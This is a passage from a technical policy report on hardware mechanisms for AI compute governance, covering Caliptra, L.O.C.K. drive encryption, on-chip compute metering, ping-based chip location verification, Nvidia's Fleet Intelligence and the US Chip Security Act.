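media secret = KDF(epoch key, data key, party key 1, ..., party key n)
```

Caliptra uses the media secret either to decrypt a stored media key or to derive one. The data's owner supplies the data key. Each party key belongs to another organisation that must consent before anyone can read the drive. The organisation consents by sending an access key, encrypted so that the server containing the drive can't read it. If any organisation refuses, Caliptra cannot compute the media secret. With no such organisations, the drive is an ordinary self-encrypting drive.

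The hard epoch key depends on a random seed in the drive's fuses. To erase the drive, its firmware burns over the seed, after which nobody can recompute the earlier media keys. Caliptra can then report the drive as erased.

The L.O.C.K. specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025) assumes attackers as capable as a nation-state, who may steal a drive, take it apart and run any firmware on it. According to the specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in storage products. Outside Caliptra, Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) also standardises a way to require several parties' authorisation to use a drive's media key.

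Two of Caliptra's founders already plan to use hardware that stays partly unusable until an outside party agrees. But they are doing this voluntarily, to protect their customers' data, and they choose the outside parties.

The method also suits a drive better than an accelerator, because a drive without its key holds only scrambled data, while an accelerator's arithmetic units can multiply numbers without a secret. The nearest equivalent on an accelerator is encrypted firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, which describes a standard boot program for the MCU, allows version 2.1 to load encrypted MCU firmware. The MCU gives Caliptra the decryption key, and Caliptra decrypts the firmware before setting the GO bit. A chip without the key would not finish booting, so licensing schemes might use the same method.

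L.O.C.K. has a weakness that would matter for such schemes. While loading a media key, Caliptra's runtime firmware handles a copy with only one layer of encryption left. CHIPS Alliance warns that malicious firmware that obtained this copy could load the media key without the data key or any party's consent. The runtime firmware must therefore erase the copy immediately after use. MacDonald and colleagues found their bugs in the runtime firmware.

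### Limits for governance

Caliptra makes all these decisions when a chip loads firmware or requests a key. Customers' programs run on the accelerator later and are not in the manifest. Listing them would be impractical because changing one line of a training program changes its hash, and the manifest has room for only 127 hashes.

Caliptra can also withdraw a GO bit, but it does so only for updates. When the MCU asks to activate new firmware, Caliptra clears the MCU's bit, which triggers a reset request. The reset begins only after the MCU acknowledges that request, so MCU firmware that never acknowledged it would keep running. Once in reset, the MCU stays there until Caliptra has copied in the new firmware and set the bit again.

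Even a successful reset of the MCU may not interrupt the accelerator's work. CHIPS Alliance requires chips to tolerate the MCU being briefly unavailable during an update. To let Caliptra stop a computation, a designer would have to connect a GO wire to the arithmetic units or their clock, and Caliptra's firmware would need a condition for turning the wire off.

L.O.C.K. has a similar limit. Once Caliptra has loaded a media key, the encryption circuit keeps it until the power goes off or the drive's firmware issues a command to remove it. An organisation that withdraws its consent in the meantime has no direct way to lock the drive. After a power cycle, however, Caliptra needs that organisation's access key again.

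Caliptra enforces whatever rule the holders of the signing keys approve. The design provides for a vendor and an owner but not for a regulator, who would have to act through one of them. A government could order vendors to sign only firmware that contains a certain limit. Or a seller could burn the hash of a regulator's key into the owner fuses before export. The buyer would then need the regulator's signature for every update to Caliptra's firmware, including urgent security fixes. Buyers would probably resist, since large cloud companies want the owner's signature to control their own machines.

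The industry is also making ownership easier to change. A specification from the Open Compute Project describes ways to install an owner's code-signing key after a device is sold. One method keeps the key only until the device loses power, while another stores it permanently and uses a second key to lock it in place. A regulator could rely only on the permanent method, and only if the chip's holder did not control the second key.

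Caliptra's protection ends at the edge of its own circuits. CHIPS Alliance leaves each chip's designer to build the circuits that respond to a GO wire by releasing a reset or granting a permission. Two accelerators could therefore contain identical copies of Caliptra, while one blocks unapproved firmware with a circuit and the other relies on the MCU's firmware to do so. Caliptra's measurements would not show the difference, so a regulator would have to examine each chip's design. In L.O.C.K., Caliptra's responsibility likewise ends once it has written the media key to an address the designer fixed in advance.

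How Caliptra handles faults shows how far the current design is from enforcement. When Caliptra has a fatal error, it clears the keys in its key vault and turns on a warning signal. During start-up, this stops the boot if the chip has failed to deliver a measurement. If the chip is already running normally, CHIPS Alliance says the chip doesn't have to handle the error immediately. It advises chip makers who can't accept a reboot to provide a way to reset Caliptra alone while the rest of the chip keeps running.

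Letting an accelerator keep running after Caliptra crashes is sensible for a data centre operator, because a fault in a small security block should not destroy days of work on thousands of accelerators. Under a governance scheme, it would give the chip's holder a reason to cause such faults, since the accelerator could then keep computing without oversight. Removing that incentive would mean stopping the accelerator whenever Caliptra fails, so honest operators would also lose work to accidental crashes.

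## Metering: counting how much computation a chip has done

Caliptra finishes most of its checks before an accelerator starts work, but a meter would have to start counting when the work starts. A trustworthy count needs a counter in the hardware, a path from the counter to the signing block that the chip's holder can't alter, storage that keeps the total when the power is off, and a signed report for the verifier. Current accelerators have usable counters and Caliptra can sign the report, but the protected path and the storage are missing.

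### What existing counters measure

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, listed the performance counters in Nvidia's H100. According to Ansari's summary of the list, the chip tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over NVLink (which connects GPUs to each other) and PCIe (which connects them to the rest of the server). O'Gara and colleagues adapt a table from the same study showing what work each quantity indicates. Heavy NVLink traffic, for example, suggests that many chips are training or running one model together. O'Gara and colleagues also cite James Petrie's argument for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the operations used in training.

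Turning the readings into a number of operations takes some calculation. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, explain how Nvidia measures the utilisation of its own GPUs. Nearly all the arithmetic in AI takes place in tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply matrices. One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. The chip constantly adjusts its clock speed to control power and temperature, so Nvidia corrects for that:

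```
utilisation = share of cycles busy × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)
```

Multiplying the result by the chip's peak speed and the elapsed time gives a number of operations. But the peak depends on the number format. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the busy-cycle counter doesn't show which format a program used. A regulator would have to assume the faster format or find out the format another way. Nvidia's profiling tools can count operations by format, but engineers have to run these tools on each program separately, and the tools slow the program down.

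Within these limits, the counters are accurate. Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 random matrix multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and format. After they corrected for padding (extra arithmetic the hardware does to fill out a matrix), at least 95% of the estimates for each combination were within two percentage points of the true utilisation.

The counters and the training software agreed less closely on real training jobs, partly because the software was wrong. Across 608 jobs, the correlation between their figures was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues removed 82 jobs affected by two errors in how the software counted operations. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation, while the counters showed 26%. The software had overestimated the operations about threefold because it misjudged the size of some of the model's layers. These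 errors were accidental, so an independent count would be useful even for honest developers.

This method covers only the tensor cores, so a dishonest developer could try to avoid using them. The work would then run much slower, since an H100's ordinary cores do one-sixteenth as many operations per clock cycle.

### Who controls the readings

The larger weakness is that the operator controls the GPU's server, where Nvidia's management software collects the readings. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program takes one sample before a piece of work and another afterwards, and Nvidia's library calculates the metrics from the two. The operator can skip a sample or change the result before anyone signs it. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined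 adversary, because Nvidia made them for debugging and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

The H100 also has a confidential computing mode, in which the chip can prove its identity and firmware with a signed report, much as Caliptra does. But the full version of this mode disables the performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the customer is doing (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). A separate developer mode restores access to them. A meter would need a third mode, in which the counters keep running but only the signing block can read them.

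### Getting a reading signed

Caliptra could sign readings from existing counters if the chip maker supplied suitable firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has access to the whole chip. Nvidia could write metering firmware for that processor and have a regulator approve it. Caliptra would record the firmware's hash at start-up and, in subsystem mode, could refuse to let any other version run. The firmware would then read the counters at intervals and, each time, send Caliptra a hash of the reading and the verifier's nonce to sign.

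The verifier would still have to trust that firmware to report the reading correctly. If the operator found a bug and took over the metering firmware after start-up, Caliptra would sign false readings and the certificates would still look correct. A chip maker could reduce this risk by wiring a dedicated counter, which no software can reset, directly to the signing block, but this would require changing the accelerator's circuits.

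Storing the total is a separate problem. Caliptra's measurement registers lose their contents when the power goes off, and its fuse counters may have as few as 64 steps. Over a five-year life, each step would have to cover about a month of work, and an operator who cut the power shortly before each step was due might never advance the counter. The firmware could save the total in ordinary flash memory, but the chip's holder could copy that memory and later restore the lower total. To prevent this, the chip would need a counter that can advance millions of times and never go back.

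The verifier could also keep the total itself. Each chip would send a signed reading every hour, and the verifier would add up the readings. If a reading was missing, the verifier would assume that the chip had run at full speed for that hour, which for an H100 using 16-bit numbers is about 3.6 × 10^18 operations. This method needs no new memory on the chip, but it needs a regular connection. The verifier would also add full-speed use to an honest operator's total whenever the network failed or a chip was waiting for repair.

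### Three designs for a meter

Ansari distinguishes three architectures for on-chip metering. The arrangement above, in which Caliptra signs readings from existing counters, belongs in the last row of this table.

| Architecture | How it counts | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of small circuits across the chip each track a usage allowance | An attacker has to defeat many separate blocks | No single enclosure protects them |
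| Guarantee processor | One trusted processor in a tamper-proof enclosure watches the accelerator's instructions and data | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure, and nobody has published its effect on speed |
| Existing counters | Firmware reads counters already on the chip | Cheapest, since the counters exist | Weakest against a dishonest holder |

The embedded blocks come from a design by Petrie. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Caliptra can't serve as the guarantee processor today because it lacks the necessary connection to the accelerator's data. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for treaties. That seems right, because a domestic regulator can also inspect billing records and prosecute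 a company for lying.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues, who gave on-chip mechanisms in general, rather than meters specifically, a rating of "low technological readiness" because they lacked functional prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

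Some parts of a meter are further along than this. Nvidia already reads counters across large numbers of its own GPUs, in one case on 6,144 GPUs over about 30 days of training. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their scheme that takes high-resolution power measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experimental system that gives a GPU several kinds of task, such as large matrix multiplications and a test of whether data is really in the GPU's own memory. The timings correlate with how hard the chip is working, but they don't give the total computation it has done. None of these projects combines a protected counter with lasting storage and a signature, so "requires R&D" is still a fair rating for a complete meter.

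### From one chip's total to a training run

A 64-bit counter can hold about 1.8 × 10^19. If it counted single operations on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 per second, about 40% of an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, it would overflow in about 13 hours. Counting in units of a million operations would make it last more than 1,400 years.

It is harder to work out what the total means. Suppose 10,000 of these chips carry out a training run of 10^26 operations:

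```
time:     10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days
per chip: 10^26 / 10,000 = 10^22 operations
```

A single chip's total can't show whether the chip took part in a large training run. The total would also be 10^22 operations if the chip had spent the same 290 days answering chatbot queries at the same speed, or working through thousands of small jobs for different customers.

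Adding up the totals of every chip on a site gives an upper limit on any run there. For a small operator, this can be enough to rule out a run above a regulatory threshold. At the same speed, 500 chips perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so no run confined to that site and that year could have crossed it. A large operator's ordinary business exceeds the threshold many times over. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for running models and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one model. The site's total would be consistent with either account.

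To show how much computation went into a particular model, the count has to be tied to that model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that whenever one chip sends an intermediate result to another, the sending chip attaches a signed receipt for the computation used to produce it. The receiving chip includes that receipt in its own receipt. A verifier could then follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and find the total computation used to produce the finished model.

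Adding up the receipts would count some work more than once. Suppose chip A does 5 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. B adds 3 units and C adds 4, and both send their results to D. B's receipt shows 8 and C's shows 9. Both include A's 5 units, so D would record 17 when the true total is 12. In training, chips exchange results after every step, so the error would grow quickly. If two chips kept adding each other's totals to their own, the recorded total would roughly double each time and be roughly a thousand times too high after about 14 exchanges.

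Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each device keep a separate tally for every chip whose work could have influenced the data. In the example, B's receipt would list A: 5 and B: 3, while C's would list A: 5 and C: 4. Because A appears by name in both, D can count it once. When two receipts give different figures for the same chip, D could keep the higher one, since a running tally only goes up. At eight bytes per tally, a list for 10,000 chips takes up 80 kilobytes, which is easy to store. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of every operation would grow by a gigabyte per second on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

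The tallies also have to stay with the model when a developer saves it and resumes training later, or the count would restart from zero. Every chip in the run has to take part, because work done on an unmetered chip has no record. The rule also has to define what counts, because hardware counters include padding and calculations the software repeats, while developers usually calculate their figures from the model's design.

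Caliptra can't issue these receipts, because they have to accompany data moving between chips at full speed. It could sign each chip's total once an hour, which is enough for the upper limit but not for linking the work to a model. Even with receipts, a developer could split a project into pieces that each stay under a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes this risk for proposals to cap operations on the chip.

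### Checking the work instead of counting it

Other proposals try to establish what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities. The verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

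A verifier can confirm an entry by repeating part of the work. In a method that Petrie and Aarne credit to Yonadav Shavit, the hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and securely stores a hash of each. During an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that led from one to the next. The verifier checks the snapshots against the hashes, then repeats the computation between two snapshots to see whether the result matches. Caliptra could sign the hashes, though other components would have to produce them. Scher and Thiergart would repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, which they call "a tall order".

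This method needs no operation counter, but chip-hours are an imprecise measure of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. If a verifier confirms 95% of the chip-hours in the 290-day example, the other 5% could conceal 5 × 10^24 operations at the original speed. If the operator ran those chips at 90% of their peak, that would rise to about 1.1 × 10^25, enough to cross the EU's threshold. A reliable meter would reduce this uncertainty, because the verifier could compare the declared work with the operations the chips had performed.

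A verifier who can't rely on anything inside the chip could measure its power draw from outside. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes an operator who controls the number format, clock speed and idle states, all of which affect how much computation the chip does with a given amount of power. A power meter alone also can't confirm that the declared work took place. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current flowing into a GPU with recordings of permitted work. It cites an earlier classifier that could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for types of model it had not seen. An operator could try to defeat such checks by training a model in the spare capacity left by a declared job, or by secretly training while the verifier makes the reference recording.

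Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, offer a more exact check. They let an operator show that a specified computation produced a certain result without revealing the confidential data involved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that checking such a proof takes little computation, but producing one is the bottleneck. Of 20 hardware designs for speeding up the proofs, only three had been tested on machine learning, all on convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images. A proof that the declared job ran also doesn't rule out other work on the same chip.

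In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list verifying computing workloads as an unsolved problem. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its scheme uses purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre and a shared, mutually verified site for confidential checks. For rules about particular training runs, repeating the computation provides better evidence than the chips' computation totals because it connects the computation to a model, but it requires much more access to the developer's secrets.

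### Privacy

Even simple counters can expose what a chip's user is doing. *NVBleed* (2025) found that accessible NVLink counters reveal the pattern of communication between GPUs, and that this information can leak between separate virtual machines in a cloud. A competitor with detailed readings might learn when a developer started a large training run and how many chips the run used. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use monitoring hardware for unreasonable surveillance of legitimate users.

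Petrie and Aarne's main answer is to check compliance on the device. A guarantee processor would examine the sensitive data there and release only a signed statement that the work complied with the rule. The chip's owner would decide whether to share it. Petrie and Aarne also propose publishing the processor's design and code so that owners could look for hidden surveillance functions. Where a rule needs more detailed records, the operator could keep them on site and open them only after an incident, or hand them over after a delay, when they are less useful to competitors.

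*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes giving the verifier only hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The underlying data would later go to a secure cluster that the verifier trusts, which would check the data without revealing it to the verifier. The operator would still need proof that the recording device sent only correct hashes.

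If a chip reports only a total, the simplest way to protect its owner's privacy is to report rarely. A monthly figure reveals little beyond how busy the chip was. But if the chip has no lasting storage, the verifier has to collect readings every hour or so to catch resets, and hourly readings from thousands of chips would show when a large run started and stopped. Lasting storage on the chip would therefore protect the owner's privacy as well as the count.

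## Location verification: showing where a chip is

A location check requires less of a chip than metering does, because outside servers do the measuring and the chip doesn't have to keep any count or record. The method is called ping-based location verification, after the "ping" messages that computers exchange to time a connection. A server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close by.

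### How a timed reply limits the distance

The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

```
d ≤ v × (RTT − processing time) / 2
```

RTT is the round-trip time, which is halved because the signal travels out and back, and v is the signal's speed. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and the chip took 2 milliseconds to sign it, the signal spent 8 milliseconds travelling, 4 in each direction, so the chip is at most 800 km away. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the limit.

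The check places the chip somewhere within a circle around the server, which is often precise enough for export controls. If the server is in Singapore, a limit of 800 km rules out China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

The 800 km figure assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air faster, at almost 300,000 km per second, so a limit that holds for any equipment has to use that speed, which gives 1,200 km. In practice, cables rarely run straight and routers add delay, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is, even when its operator isn't trying to deceive the verifier.

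Each additional server gives another circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. If a server in Bangkok, about 1,400 km from Singapore, placed the same chip within 1,000 km of Bangkok, the chip would have to be where the two circles overlap, around the Malay Peninsula.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this method on a rented cloud server containing a GPU. The reply times ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data centre locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one recorded a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, probably because its operator had registered the wrong place. The method discards circles that conflict with the rest. However, nobody was trying to cheat in this test, and the measurements timed the server rather than the GPU inside it.

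### What the chip's holder can and can't fake

The holder can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A delay enlarges the circles, but the chip is still inside all of them. The chip can't sign in advance, because nobody can predict the nonce. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least 38 milliseconds over fibre. A company that receives the challenge in Singapore and forwards it to Shanghai faces the same minimum delay.

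A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, since it could come from a smuggled chip or from a legally held one with a poor connection. If a regulator accepted slow replies, smugglers would deliberately delay theirs. An effective rule would require the holder to show that the chip is in a permitted area, and would treat a slow or missing reply as a failure to do so. Some honest operators would then have to explain network faults, or give inspectors access to data centres that they keep off the internet.

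A reply also shows only where the chip was at that moment. A buyer could pass a check and ship the chip abroad the next day, so the server has to repeat the check.

Any computer can answer an ordinary ping, so without the signature, a machine near the server could reply on behalf of a chip on another continent. A machine with a copy of the chip's private key could do the same. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

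Satellite positioning would be far more precise than delay-based checks, but a nearby transmitter can imitate the radio signals that a GPS receiver relies on. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that delay-based checks would be harder to fool and still precise enough for export controls.

### How signing time affects precision

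Caliptra has one small processor and handles one mailbox command at a time. A challenge would have to pass through the server's network card, its main processor and the accelerator's firmware before reaching the mailbox, where it might wait behind another command. The reply would return by the same route.

Slow signing doesn't make the distance estimate less precise if it always takes the same time, because the server can subtract that time. When signing time varies, the server can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could have signed, and it has to count any signing time beyond that as possible distance. The table uses invented signing times for a chip 300 km from the server, on a connection where routers add 1 millisecond.

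| Signing time | Round trip | Server subtracts | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 ms | 24 ms | 20 ms | 400 km |
| Between 15 and 25 ms, this time 25 ms | 29 ms | 15 ms | 1,400 km |
| Between 15 and 25 ms, fastest of many replies 15.5 ms | 19.5 ms | 15 ms | 450 km |
| 20 ms, but the server doesn't know the minimum | 24 ms | Nothing | 2,400 km |

Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply removes most of the variation. Subtracting too much for signing time is a more serious mistake. If the server subtracts 20 milliseconds but the holder gets the chip to sign in 10, perhaps by raising its clock speed, the chip could be 1,000 km beyond the calculated limit. The manufacturer would have to establish a minimum signing time that the holder could not get below.

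The timing precision a regulator needs depends on how far the verifying server is from the border. With a server in Singapore, a regulator can rule out China even with an error of several milliseconds. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, so with a server there, the regulator could rule out the mainland only if less than 2 milliseconds of the delay were unexplained.

Cryptographers have a technique called distance bounding, which can remove the signature from the timed part of the exchange:

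1. The chip picks a secret random number and sends the server a signed hash of it. This fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The server sends a nonce and starts its clock.
3. A simple circuit on the chip combines the nonce with the secret number, bit by bit, and returns the result immediately. The server stops its clock.
4. The chip signs the nonce and the secret number and sends them to the server, which checks them against the hash and the timed reply.

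Step 3 takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. A machine near the server can't respond in the chip's place because it doesn't have the secret number. The holder could try to learn the number early by sending the chip a nonce of their own, but the chip's final signature would then cover the wrong nonce.

Caliptra's existing functions suit steps 1 and 4. Step 3 needs a fast circuit with its own route to the network, which Caliptra lacks. If the accelerator's ordinary firmware handled step 3 instead, a holder who had taken over that firmware could pass the secret number to a machine near the server. For country-level checks, the fastest of many ordinary signed replies is probably good enough, since internet delays would make the result imprecise anyway.

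### What Caliptra supplies and what it leaves out

Caliptra supplies a key unique to one chip, the manufacturer's certificate for that key, and a new signature for each nonce. Its reports can also show whether the chip started with an approved version of the firmware that handles the location check.

Caliptra can sign the reply to a location check, but it has no network connection, so other components must deliver the challenge and return the reply. Someone also has to run and protect the servers used for the check. Caliptra's specification doesn't guarantee how quickly it will sign. Caliptra also has no function that responds to a bad result, so a chip in the wrong country would keep working unless someone combined the check with a licence.

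Most of these missing parts are outside the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) mentions a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, which has its own attestation key and doesn't need Caliptra for this. Wider use would require new or updated software on the chip to communicate with the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, could then periodically ask exporters or users to start a check with the nearest server. IAPS also found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Unlike a trustworthy meter, it would not need new circuits.

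The check also reveals little about the chip's user. Scher and Thiergart note that it can disclose only a chip's general location and that inspectors don't need physical access.

### How ping-based checks compare with inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of locating exported chips in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. They reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, ping-based checks, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise explained the results in the interview with Tavenner.

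They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This result is about cost-effectiveness, so it doesn't show that ping-based checks would find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

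Even an imperfect check would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on evading it. That could help BIS, whose resources Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as extremely constrained. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. An inspector can find that a chip is missing even if someone has copied its key to pass the location check.

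### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own location tool began as an optional service for monitoring GPUs. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as software that customers install themselves and that reads data from GPUs without changing their settings. In the same announcement, the company said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

Reuters reported that the software could also estimate which country a GPU was in. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the software does this by combining attestation data from the GPU with the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the estimate as nearly as accurate as IP geolocation, which estimates a location from an internet address. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell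 chips and was considering adding it to older generations, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits and covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after shipment. Bloomberg described the change as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia announced the change the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress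 about chips that had reportedly reached China.

The GPU signs only part of the evidence that Fleet Intelligence collects. A software agent on the server requests firmware measurements from each GPU. The GPU signs them, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. According to Nvidia, these checks run daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't attest it.

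Nvidia's user guides describe a location reported by software. *Grouping and Tagging* explains that the agent sends the service a "compute zone", a label for a region or data centre, and that users can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. In *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, the operator supplies the label when enrolling a server. The label is optional, the operator can overwrite it later, and another command disconnects the agent from the service. This suits a company organising its own inventory, but an auditor who relied on the label would learn only what the operator had entered.

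The network delay that Reuters described is better evidence, but only if the GPU's signature is part of the timed exchange. Nvidia's guides don't describe including it. If the software times the connection and collects the signed firmware report separately, an operator could run the agent in Singapore and forward only the attestation requests to a GPU in China. The software would then receive a genuine signature and measure a delay consistent with Singapore.

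Timing the signed reply itself would expose the forwarding. Nvidia already has most of what this requires, since its newer GPUs can sign measurements and the agent stores the address of a nonce service. The guides were written before the new requirement, and Nvidia could strengthen the location evidence before audits depend on it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Both ping-based checks and periodic audits qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose among about four options.

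Rehman criticises the word "periodic", because auditors who come on a predictable schedule give the operator time to move chips in or out. Rehman also compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill of May 2025:

| Step | Committee text, March 2026 | Original bill, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism for exported chips | Within one year of enactment | Within 180 days |
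| Commerce makes a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within one year of enactment | Within 180 days |
| Commerce completes an assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within two years of enactment | Within one year |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | Mandatory |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not take effect until December 2027, and any stronger one might not until the end of 2030. New hardware is more likely to come up in the later assessment, because Commerce could meet the first deadline with audits or software.

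The reporting rule would require companies to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once they have had a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A chip that stopped replying would therefore trigger a report even without evidence that it had moved. The rule doesn't switch the chip off, so BIS would then have to investigate.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, Rehman wrote that Congress was negotiating the act as part of that bill and that the final text was due in December. Politico called the Senate Banking chair's support for a group of chip bills a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

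The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the spending that Congress would have to approve at $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, recalled that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account, which he gave in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

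Foster supports the bill and said that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Foster's account is consistent with Nvidia's public actions. The company has built a tool that can estimate which country a GPU is in, and it now requires some customers to use it.

The charge of infeasibility is also hard to defend given the committee's text, which calls for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time, and allows audits. The association's objection about testing is stronger. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes methods of tracking chips as mature, but a prototype on an H100 and a monitoring service for willing customers don't show that ping-based checks would withstand smugglers who physically control the hardware.

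Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. That objection is weaker against occasional checks that only have to establish which country a chip is in. The article's stronger objection is that a GPU in Singapore could be running regional services for a US company, or it could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Both would pass the same location check. The Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access to chips, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Enforcing those rules requires evidence about a cloud company's customers, which neither Caliptra nor a timed reply can provide.

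## Licensing: making operation depend on a signed permission

A chip that fails a location check keeps working. A government can't reliably switch it off remotely either, because the holder can disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from radio signals. Offline licensing needs no off signal, because the chip works only while it holds a valid licence. An authority can stop the chip by not issuing the next licence.

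### The licence protocol

In its general form, the protocol has six steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce and sends it out with its identity, in a request signed with its private key.
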